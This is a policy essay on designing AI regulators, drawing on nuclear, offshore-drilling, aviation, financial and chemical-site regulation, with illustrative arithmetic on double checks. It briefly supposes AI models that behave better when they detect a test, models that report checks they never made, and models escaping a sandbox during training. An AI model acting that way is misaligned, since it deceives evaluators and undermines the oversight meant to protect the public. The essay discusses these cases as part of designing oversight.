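The usual objection to fees is that companies should not pay their own examiners. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding of AI tests with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. They directly criticize a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms pay for and a government commission supervises.

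The comparison is fair for evaluators that a developer can choose, but less convincing for compulsory fees to a single regulator. A company selling bonds could switch to another rating agency, and builders before the Grenfell fire could often choose a different building inspector. A nuclear company cannot replace ONR with a more lenient regulator.

Another problem with AI is that so few companies would fund the regulator. If five developers funded a British regulator equally and one left the country, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income. Its managers would know this when deciding whether to refuse a training run. A reserve fund, or a Treasury guarantee to cover the loss, would make that pressure easier to resist.

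Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund anyone who writes the safety standards. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to the companies' models, including unreleased ones, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

Developers already support some public AI work in Britain. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, a research programme on making AI behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute to up to £200 million of credits for using AI models at a new biosecurity laboratory. These arrangements are reasonable for research, but if AISI became a regulator, it would have to stop accepting voluntary gifts from the companies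 it regulated, or at least put those gifts under independent control.

### What would settle the question

Britain's Health and Safety Executive still regulates both offshore platforms and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the rail regulator each cover one industry. Researchers could therefore compare broad and specialised regulators in the same year, which would avoid some of the problems with comparing periods before and after a disaster.

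To judge whether covering many industries weakens a regulator's expertise, ministers would first need to know, for each kind of specialist, how many posts are empty, how long they take to fill, what they pay and how many people leave for the companies they regulated. If HSE has more vacancies than ONR for similar engineers on similar salaries, the range of industries it covers may be part of the reason. If the difference disappears once pay is equal, ministers could solve the problem with a new pay scale.

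Time to decision is also a useful measure of expertise, provided that researchers always measure it from the arrival of a complete application and include pending cases. They should record separately how long the regulator waited for the applicant to answer questions. Otherwise, an agency that rejects bad applications quickly may look more expert than one that helps companies correct them.

Neither measure shows whether the decisions were right. To find out, independent engineers would have to re-examine a sample of approved safety cases without knowing what the regulator had decided, and count the serious faults the regulator missed. An AI regulator could check its containment decisions in a similar way by hiring an outside team to try to break out of a sandbox that its own staff had approved.

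Before they choose a design, ministers could compare AI recruitment at HSE and AISI by advertising 20 posts at each, with the same salary and duties, and seeing who applies. They could then change the salary and advertise again. This would cost very little compared with setting up the wrong regulator, although candidates might reasonably ask what powers they would have in the job.

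## Can one body promote, test and enforce without conflict?

Skilled staff are of little use if the regulator has reasons to ignore their findings. It may have another job that conflicts with safety, such as helping the industry grow. It may also depend so heavily on a few companies that it adopts their views.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is fairly well protected from both industry influence and conflicting duties, because it covers many industries and has almost entirely one purpose. A regulator for AI alone would deal with the same handful of companies every week, so it would find it harder to keep its distance from them. Many point-of-use regulators have duties on growth or competition as well as safety. American regulators of dangerous industries have had both problems, and official inquiries describe three cases in detail.

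### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both developing civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Two years later a company wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers said there was not yet enough evidence that it could operate safely there. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and kept the advice confidential. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966.

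In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) separated its safety staff from the staff who developed reactors, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. Public hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the AEC's experts doubted whether the emergency cooling systems in commercial reactors would work. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated safety, and a separate agency developed the technology.

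The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and some of its attitudes. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny. The commission found that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. A government that staffed an AI regulator with officials who had spent years attracting AI investment could expect a similar bias.

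### The offshore regulator that split and merged again

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed for drilling, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil.

The agency already had a bad reputation. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) describes a 2008 report in which the department's inspector general said that MMS employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and taken drugs and had sex with employees of the companies they regulated.

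The Interior Department began to break up MMS within about a month of the explosion, and by October 2011 it had created separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. An independent commission found that keeping leasing and safety together created dangerous conflicts of interest, according to *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from the environmental campaign group NRDC.

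The Trump administration has reversed part of this reform. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order in July (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The new Marine Minerals Administration combines leasing with safety, while revenue collection stays separate, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle*.

The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives better safety and simpler administration as reasons for the merger. An association of offshore companies told AP that two overlapping agencies can cause inconsistencies and delays. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that Democrats in Congress fear weaker oversight and have asked for an investigation. It is too early to judge the new body's safety record.

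### The FAA and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. But the FAA has continued to depend on the companies it regulates, because employees on the manufacturers' payroll carry out some of its checks.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

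The House transportation committee's inquiry, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA and pilots, and that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about problems without passing them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions at Boeing's request.

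Removing the FAA's duty to promote aviation was therefore not enough. An AI regulator with too few testers could come to depend on developers in the same way, even if safety were its only legal duty. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf and banned company managers from interfering with those employees' work. An AI law could apply both rules to the evaluators that developers hire.

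### Do agencies with several jobs perform worse?

Inquiries follow disasters, so they reveal little about agencies that do several jobs adequately. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a doctoral dissertation that became a book in 2017, covers a much wider group of agencies. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office scored government programmes, partly on how well they achieved their goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 federal agencies and averaged each agency's scores for results, giving more weight to better-funded programmes.

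| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about nine points below the rest, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was about the same after Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and parent department.

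These agencies scored poorly on both regulation (49.0) and their other work (48.2), which does not fit the usual account that agencies neglect safety for more attractive tasks. Most other combinations, such as giving grants and doing research, were not clearly linked to lower scores.

The scores have weaknesses. Only 11 of the agencies were purely regulators, and officials working for President George W. Bush gave noticeably higher marks to agencies with conservative reputations. The scores also measured progress towards stated goals, so an agency could score well by completing all its planned inspections and still miss the fault that later caused a disaster.

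Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue made MMS careless about safety. The revenue staff and the offshore staff worked largely in different places, had different skills and used poorly connected computer systems. The notorious misconduct was mainly among the revenue staff.

Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, so a conflict there was more plausible, but Carrigan puts much of the responsibility on politicians. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and the public all wanted more domestic oil, and a 1995 law encouraged companies to drill in deep water. MMS had begun discussing safety-management standards with the industry in 1991, but companies did not have to follow them until after the 2010 spill. Governments that leave AI safety standards voluntary while urging companies to build faster put similar pressure on their officials.

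On this reading, the 2026 merger reunites the two jobs that could conflict, while keeping apart the two that had little effect on each other. It may still bring benefits, since the two agencies that shared the offshore work before 1982 duplicated some tasks and overlooked others.

Carrigan also built a mathematical model of when politicians should give two jobs to one agency. A single agency can move staff between the jobs as conditions change, which is harder to arrange between separate agencies. This flexibility is most useful when changes in the industry affect the two jobs in unrelated ways, but an agency unsure of its priorities also does the most damage under those conditions.

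*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) later gave a more specific explanation for the poor scores. Agencies with more programmes do worse largely because they have to take conflicting attitudes towards the people they deal with. A department would have this difficulty if one office was helping OpenAI win foreign customers while another was deciding whether to block its next model.

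### Why safety may lose

Economic theory gives a reason to expect safety in particular to suffer. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well.

Suppose an official divides a 40-hour week between promoting AI exports and checking model safety. Ministers can count export deals but cannot easily see the accidents that safety checks prevent, so they give the official three points of credit for an hour of export work and two for an hour of safety work.

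- Credit = 3 × export hours + 2 × safety hours
- All exports: 3 × 40 = 120 points
- Half and half: (3 × 20) + (2 × 20) = 100 points
- All safety: 2 × 40 = 80 points

If the official finds both tasks equally tiring and cares only about credit, the official will spend no time on safety, even if it earns only slightly less credit. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward only what it can measure. It may also do better to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

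Real officials have professional pride and a fear of disasters, so few would neglect safety completely. Carrigan's finding that agencies do equally badly at both jobs seems to count against the theory. But the budget office's scores would not have reflected neglect of anything that nobody had found a way to measure.

A body that deals only with safety has a milder version of this conflict. Britain's Building Safety Regulator takes longer than 12 weeks to approve a new tower, and that delay is much easier to see than any faults its engineers overlooked. This puts it under pressure to approve buildings on time, and an AI regulator with a 30-day deadline would face the same pressure when approving models.

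### Should the testers also enforce?

Testing and enforcement both serve safety, so combining them is less worrying than combining safety with promotion. The debate in Britain is mostly about whether companies would still trust the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) if it could punish them.

The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to be an independent technical body, comparable to Britain's National Physical Laboratory. It would monitor developers and report publicly on whether they complied with the rules, but would not enforce them. Ministers could use AISI's evidence to impose penalties until Parliament chose a regulator.

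The separation is rather thin, because a company fined on AISI's evidence will not care much that a minister, rather than AISI, signed the order. The paper's contributors included a co-founder of Anthropic and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta. They did not necessarily agree with all of it, but developers have an obvious interest in a tester without powers.

Ritchie and the Tony Blair Institute agree that AISI should not enforce rules, but disagree about what information it should share with regulators. Ritchie wants a stricter separation between AISI and the regulator. He points out that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the competition and communications regulators, and argues that financial regulation solved a similar problem decades ago. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to share relevant information with other regulators so they could hold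 developers to account.

Trust has brought AISI unusual access. CEPA, an American think tank that works on Europe, notes that AISI was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos. Within a week, AISI published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. But Anthropic later decided not to submit Mythos 5.1, which shows that staying out of enforcement does not guarantee access.

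ControlAI's plan to make AISI the regulator would let the people who find a danger act on it. But the plan put AISI under the now-abolished Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also had the job of attracting AI investment. This arrangement would have repeated the AEC's fault of making a single boss responsible for both growth and safety.

American aviation keeps some safety reports confidential without making tests voluntary. In 1975 the FAA tried running a scheme for pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator. Since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA instead, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Manufacturers still have to satisfy the FAA before they can sell an aircraft.

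Britain could do the same with AI. Developers would have to submit their models to the regulator's tests, while AISI would receive reports of early doubts and near misses that the regulator could not use to punish them. This would be especially useful for training and internal deployment, which outsiders know least about. AISI would need an exception that let it warn the regulator of imminent danger.

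The arrangement's main drawback is that it needs a second team of testers, and Britain doesn't have enough testers for one. AISI staff could also carry out the compulsory tests, but those who do should not be the same people who receive information shared in confidence.

### A regulator run by the industry

Some people want developers to run the regulator themselves, under government supervision. Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokers. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), every brokerage firm must join FINRA, which writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members, and can fine or expel them. Its budget is $1.3 billion.

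The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's major rules and hears appeals. Minor rules take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas thinks this speed would suit AI. He also argues that compulsory membership would let a developer spend longer on safety without losing customers to a less careful rival, because the rival would have to follow the same rules.

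Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body of this kind on 14 July 2026. Nguyen and colleagues write that under Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later required to release a model in the United States.

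Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The body proposed in that plan would report to the SEC. A 30-day review before release would not by itself control training or internal use.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) fills in much of the missing detail and proposes a body that would oversee more of the developers' work. Its staff would audit training, and a model would have to pass safety tests even if a company planned to use it only internally. The body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress does not allow federal agencies to do. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund it, so no single developer could threaten its income. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor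 could write one instead.

The staff would work full-time for the regulator, unlike the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA. But Thomas would borrow employees from developers for the committees that draft rules.

In his April article he proposed giving every developer a seat on the board, but in July he proposed that developers elect a smaller number of industry governors, with independent governors outnumbering them by two or three. For comparison, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

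But each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the existing independent ones. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen member companies, and a few large ones could agree to reject anyone likely to be strict. Because the industry could veto each independent governor, having a majority of them is not very reassuring.

Thomas answers the general charge that industry would control a private body by arguing that a government agency may be no more independent. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, but he could not dismiss a private body's board. This is a serious advantage, although the supervisor that approves the body's rules and budget would still answer to the president.

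### What critics say about the FINRA model

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but think its success will depend on its design. They warn of "composition drift", in which the public members of a board acquire conflicts of interest over time. Counting public and industry seats would not reveal these conflicts.

They also expect allied governments to hesitate to accept safety certificates from a body that American companies fund, and would reserve seats for those governments. Because a developer can change a model after a test, they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of the model. They think the body should admit that its early results deserve only provisional confidence.

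The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that self-regulation tends to come under increasing government control. When Congress set up self-regulation for financial markets in the 1930s, the SEC's chairman described government as keeping a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after self-regulation had failed to prevent abuses, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the industry's rules and discipline.

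The Constitution adds to this pressure, because Congress generally cannot give private bodies coercive power without close government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking an AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so courts would presumably want at least as much supervision of a private AI regulator. That supervision would remove some of the speed that makes a private body attractive.

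Cato would create several small private bodies instead, each under an existing agency. One for cyber risks might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set common minimum standards. Private experts would do the testing, but the government would make or promptly review any decision to fine a company or block a model.

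Cato is right to separate testing from coercion, but dividing the work by type of risk does not suit training. A sandbox has to contain a model whatever it might do after escaping, so several bodies would have to examine the same sandbox or rely on one another's work. Cato also wants evaluators to compete and admits that developers might look for the most lenient one. Before the Grenfell Tower fire, builders could choose their own inspectors, which is a good reason to take that risk seriously.

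### Can the Commerce Department regulate AI?

The main bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Department of Commerce, much of whose work is helping American business. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, including models. CAISI, which is part of the department, is also officially tasked with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Its officials could end up arguing abroad that a model needs no further checks while deciding at home whether it is safe to release.

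Export licences may also bring in money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. A department that helped to raise such revenue and also regulated AI safety would have a conflict of interest similar to the one critics saw in the Minerals Management Service (MMS).

Commerce can act against a developer, as its export controls on Fable 5 showed. But Thomas notes that the government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI through informal negotiations. Outsiders cannot tell how much the safety evidence influenced the outcome.

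Thomas writes that Commerce "leans pro-industry", but he would still put the supervisor there because CAISI already has the experts and he believes any agency will now follow the president's politics. He would move CAISI's model testing into the new supervisor and leave its international work and technical standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Separate units inside one department can help, if Carrigan is right about MMS. Congress tried something similar with the Federal Reserve after the 2008 financial crisis. It kept bank supervision alongside interest-rate policy, because each gave officials information useful for the other, but created a vice chairman for supervision. It also put consumer protection in a bureau with its own head. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary for AI security would give safety a similar advocate at Commerce.

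The difficulty is at the top of the department, because the commerce secretary, who is responsible for selling American AI abroad, could also block or suspend dangerous AI work under the SAFE Act and the July version of FRONTIER. From 1961, the AEC likewise had separate staff for promotion and regulation under the same bosses, and Congress eventually decided that this separation was not enough.

If Congress still chooses Commerce, it could give the AI export programme to another department and let the safety unit publish its findings, except for dangerous details, without the secretary's permission. The secretary could still overrule the unit and let a dangerous model through, but Congress could require a signed explanation each time the unit is overruled.

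## Gaps, overlaps and the value of a second check

If the commerce secretary overruled the department's safety unit and approved a dangerous model, no other federal regulator would be responsible for stopping it. A second regulator with its own power to refuse approval might catch the mistake. It would also cost money, ask developers for many of the same documents and sometimes block a safe model.

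Governments usually treat this kind of overlap as waste. According to a respectable theory, it can make a system safer, but only under conditions that real regulators often fail to meet.

### Why two regulators can be safer than one

Landau, an American political scientist, made the case for overlap in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He had been on an airliner with a faulty rudder, and the pilot landed it safely by using other features of the aircraft. He argued that airliners are reliable because they have so much built-in redundancy.

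Landau thought public bodies needed some redundancy too. He warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" would have no way to detect its errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

Backup parts help only if they don't all fail together. Two sets of brakes that share one hydraulic pipe are not much safer than one set.

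Heimann extended Landau's theory in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), a study of NASA. An agency can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by holding back a safe one. If one objection is enough to stop a launch, adding a second reviewer makes the first error rarer and the second more common. If both reviewers must object, the effect is reversed.

The evening before *Challenger*'s last flight in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. This gave NASA a second opinion, but the engineers could not stop the launch. NASA officials objected to the advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

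### The arithmetic of a second regulator

Suppose a regulator misses 10% of the dangerous projects it reviews and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones, and a second regulator has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for an AI regulator.

If either regulator can stop a project:

- Dangerous projects missed: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%
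- Safe projects wrongly stopped: 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

If both must agree to stop it:

- Dangerous projects missed: 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19%
- Safe projects wrongly stopped: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

A second regulator can therefore nearly double the number of missed dangers if the law makes the two agree before anyone acts.

| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Dangerous projects missed | Safe projects wrongly stopped |
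|---|---|---|
| One regulator covering every case | 10% | 5% |
| Two regulators, either can stop a project | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two regulators, both must agree to stop it | 19% | 0.25% |
| Either can stop it, but half of each one's misses share a cause | 5.3% | 9.75% |
| Either can stop it, but 10% of cases fall to neither | 10.9% | 8.8% |

Whether a second veto is worth having depends on how much harm a missed danger would do. If 20 projects in 1,000 are dangerous, one regulator misses two of them on average and wrongly stops 49 safe projects. Two regulators with separate vetoes miss 0.2 and wrongly stop about 96. The second veto adds roughly 26 needless stops for each extra danger it catches. That would be far too many for a product that could do little harm, but quite few for a model that could kill thousands of people. A needless stop can also end after an appeal or another week of tests,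 while it may be impossible to recapture a model that has escaped.

The benefit of a second check shrinks quickly when the regulators share a weakness. Suppose each still misses 10% of dangers, but half of those misses have a shared cause, such as relying on the developer's own tests. Both regulators then miss the same 5% of dangers, and adding more regulators with that weakness wouldn't help catch them. Independent mistakes about the same danger add about 0.3%, which gives the 5.3% in the table. A third regulator with the same weakness would barely lower that figure.

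Two checks of an AI model are likely to share weaknesses. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could mislead two teams as easily as one, particularly if both teams learned their methods at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A second check is most useful when the second team designs its own tests and has its own access to the model.

Gaps do even more damage. If 10% of cases fall to neither regulator, every danger among them gets through, and the total missed is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.01) = 10.9%, which is more than one regulator covering everything would miss. If half of each regulator's misses share a cause with the other's, a gap of only 5% cancels the benefit of the second regulator. Such gaps occur in practice. The Grenfell inquiry criticised divided responsibility, and nobody fully monitors AI in recruitment. A government should therefore look for gaps before it pays for a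 second regulator to check the same cases.

The arithmetic also assumes that a regulator works just as hard when it knows another regulator is checking the same project. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) drops that assumption and models agencies that choose how much effort to make and may not share the government's aims. Each may then leave the hard work to the other. In the example here, two regulators with separate vetoes would do worse together than one diligent regulator only if each missed at least 32% of dangers, about three times the diligent regulator's rate. That is a large drop in diligence, but it could happen if both teams are tired and each assumes the other has checked the details.

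### One authority made of two regulators

Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, two regulators act as one "competent authority" for British chemical plants and fuel depots. One is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), or the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) at nuclear sites, and the other is the environmental agency for England, Wales or Scotland (HSE, *The COMAH Competent Authority*).

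It makes sense for both HSE and the Environment Agency to inspect a site because one leaking tank can burn workers and poison a river. The two regulators examine the same valves with different accidents in mind, so they are less likely to miss the same fault.

All five bodies signed ONR's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), which describes how they divide the work. The two regulators responsible for a site choose an "intervention manager" from either organisation to take the operational lead. HSE or ONR still normally leads on danger to people, and the environmental agency on danger to the environment. They plan inspections together and share intelligence, sometimes including legal advice. To avoid giving the operator contradictory answers, they agree on a position before replying, and the intervention manager normally sends the reply.

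If the regulators disagree, local staff try to settle the matter first, then their managers, then a national support group, and finally a group of senior managers from all five bodies. The memorandum sets no deadline and gives nobody a casting vote. The regulators do not impose the disputed requirement on the operator until they agree, unless one of them believes there is a significant or imminent danger to people or the environment.

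The joint authority uses both rules in the arithmetic. Ordinary demands need both regulators' agreement, which spares operators needless work, but either regulator can act alone when the danger is serious. This compromise is sensible for a chemical plant, where inspectors can often recognise an urgent danger. It would be riskier for AI, because a poorly monitored training run may look normal until the model escapes. An AI version should hold the run until the regulators resolve their disagreement.

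Joint planning also has a drawback. HSE's *Understanding COMAH* tells operators that inspectors check a sample of the most important safety controls. Two regulators that choose the sample together avoid inspecting the same pump twice, but they lose the chance that one would pick a faulty pump the other had left out.

Two regulators can also both miss a fault. The joint authority already oversaw the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire when an explosion there injured more than 40 people in December 2005. A tank had overflowed because its fuel gauge stuck and the backup switch that should have stopped the filling did not work.

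The COMAH Regulations count as health and safety regulations under the 1974 Act, according to the UK government's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, so ministers could perhaps create a similar authority for AI training by regulation.

### The nuclear review of 2025

British nuclear projects have a messier version of this overlap. In 2025 Keir Starmer's government appointed a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to find ways of building faster without lowering safety. The economist John Fingleton, who once ran the Office of Fair Trading, led it.

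*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that as many as six regulators can oversee one defence project, with none of them in charge. A project needs several approvals, and the lack of any one can halt it. A system with this many vetoes should miss few dangers but stop a lot of safe work.

His clearest example of needless work is Winfrith, an old reactor site where contractors were removing asbestos. After four years of progress, a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of the approved plan. The site operator had to get an asbestos licence even though its contractor already held one. This took 12 months and cost about £8.5 million, including the delay to the next phase, but did not change how anyone did the work.

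A regulator can also stop a project without knowing it. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided a cheaper, modular way of building partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked. Decisions like this would never appear in a regulator's records, so overlapping vetoes may do more harm than anyone can measure.

Fingleton objects that several regulators look at the same equipment "through different lenses". Landau would have called that an advantage. Both can be right, because a second review helps when it might find something the first missed, which the extra licence at Winfrith could not do. Fingleton also found that some regulators and operators outsource much of their assessment work to consultancies. If both sides use the same small group of consultants, several reviews of a project may amount to only one independent check.

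His evidence about delay is stronger than his evidence about danger. The taskforce's job was to speed up projects, and it accepted that the British industry already had an excellent safety record. Nobody knows how much the overlap contributed to that record.

### A referee for the regulators

Fingleton's main structural proposal is a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members. It would have the final say on major decisions about safety, security, the environment and planning, and would settle disputes between regulators. ONR would keep day-to-day enforcement at existing plants. The head of ONR would chair the commission, and a deputy would take over when the head had a conflict of interest. The prime minister would appoint the independent members.

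Such a referee would close the main gap in the chemical-site arrangement, where a dispute can go on indefinitely. But a body with the final say on everything is also a single point of failure. The commission would have a secondary duty to promote speed and low cost, which raises the familiar question of whether that duty would conflict with its main one.

The review also proposes that ONR and the Environment Agency each appoint an internal challenger for important projects to question decisions that are too cautious. It does not propose a challenger for decisions that are too lenient. OpenAI's plan for training runs has a colleague look for weaknesses in the safety argument, and a regulator would benefit from having both kinds of challenger.

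In the nearer term, Fingleton wanted ONR to become the default "lead regulator" on large projects that involve several bodies, and to merge with the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The general aim was to have, as far as possible, no more than one regulator for each type of hazard.

The UK government accepted nearly all the proposals. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) acknowledged that no organisation could settle disputes between nuclear regulators. It promised a commission by summer 2028 and the merger by the end of that year. ONR was to take the lead role, as a single point of contact for companies, by the end of March.

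### How far a lead regulator can lead

The new role draws on a group at Sellafield, a nuclear site in Cumbria, where six organisations have met quarterly since 2014 to speed up the clean-up of old waste. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) calls the group a proven success. But only two of its six members are regulators, and another is the company that runs the site. Fingleton adds that similar groups have worked less well elsewhere, perhaps because the other sites had no emergency that everyone recognised. A method that relies on a shared goal is not much use when two regulators disagree about whether something is safe.

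A single project can already have more than one lead regulator. Defra's *Faster approvals for clean energy projects to protect families from rising bills* says that the Environment Agency became Lead Environmental Regulator for Sizewell C, a planned nuclear power station, in April 2026. Sizewell C therefore has a lead regulator for the environment as well as ONR, the default lead for nuclear projects.

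Lawyers have asked how much a lead regulator can do without new powers. 39 Essex Chambers' commentary *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* describes the role as a move towards centralisation and raises the issue of independent regulators' constitutional position. The Environment Agency still has its own legal duties, and ONR cannot overrule it just because ONR is the lead regulator. Giving ONR that power would take legislation. The chambers' article *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* lists the commission and the lead regulator among the reforms a bill might include. Ministers were still preparing the bill in June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power* (2026).

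*UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that ONR had set up a Lead Nuclear Regulator Group by September to resolve problems earlier. The Environment Agency supported the reforms but told ministers that it needed enough nuclear experts to carry them out. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the programme's 47 recommendations.

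Critics object to the reforms for different reasons. Sophie Bolt, the general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, argues that cutting regulations will make the industry more dangerous (Bolt (2026), in *Regulations & Accidents*). She objects to weaker rules, which is a separate issue from who enforces them. Winfrith could have operated with one fewer asbestos licence under equally strict rules.

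The official Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) advises caution about a single authority for waste disposal because ONR and the Environment Agency have complementary expertise and already work well together. It also warns that a new approach could focus on design and construction and leave the running of existing sites short of resources. CoRWM's view of the two regulators deserves some weight because it has seen them at work, and that view suggests that the government should keep the second check on waste even if it removes some others.

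### When a model moves from training to many uses

Suppose an AI regulator's testers find, at a hold point during training, that a model sometimes reports checks it never made. The developer reduces the fault but cannot remove it. This would be a nuisance in a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it could kill someone in a system that checks drug doses. The hospital that buys that system does not know what happened during training.

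**A lead regulator** would help most before release. The AI regulator could collect questions from AISI and the security services, set one timetable and give the developer a single contact. It could do the same during internal deployment, when no hospital or bank is involved yet. If a fault appeared after release, the lead regulator would know about it and whom to warn, but it could not make the medicines regulator act. A developer might also present the lead regulator's approval as approval from all the bodies involved.

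The lead regulator would also have to change as the model moved into hospitals and banks, and cases can get lost in a handover. The law could keep the AI regulator responsible for a use until another regulator accepted it in writing. British law already lets HSE and a local council assign a workplace to one of them when the rules don't make clear which is responsible. Nobody made that sort of decision in time at Dudgeons Wharf. If no regulator accepted a use, the AI regulator would have to deal with it or tell Parliament that it could not. This would not quickly create expertise in recruitment, but it would make one regulator responsible for the problem.

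**A joint authority** would go further by having the AI regulator and the medicines regulator examine the dose-checking system together, agree on a position and send the hospital one answer. The AI regulator knows how the model tends to fail, and the medicines regulator knows which failures a nurse would catch, so each could find faults the other missed. Both would have to staff every case, which they could not do for every use of a popular model. They could reserve the arrangement for uses where one fault might kill several people.

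HSE and the AI regulator could form the joint authority for training runs, with either able to stop a run. The extra needless stops are easiest to accept here because frontier runs are few and fairly easy to pause. The second check would be worth the money only if HSE brought its own testers or its own questions. If HSE just reread the AI regulator's file, it would miss nearly everything the AI regulator missed.

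Separate vetoes become unworkable after release if each regulator can block the whole model. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some remit over AI. If each wrongly objected to 5% of safe models, independently of the others, and any objection kept a model off the market, they would block about 49% of safe models (1 − 0.95^13). Each regulator should therefore be able to stop only uses in its own field, and should ask the AI regulator to act when it finds a fault in the model itself.

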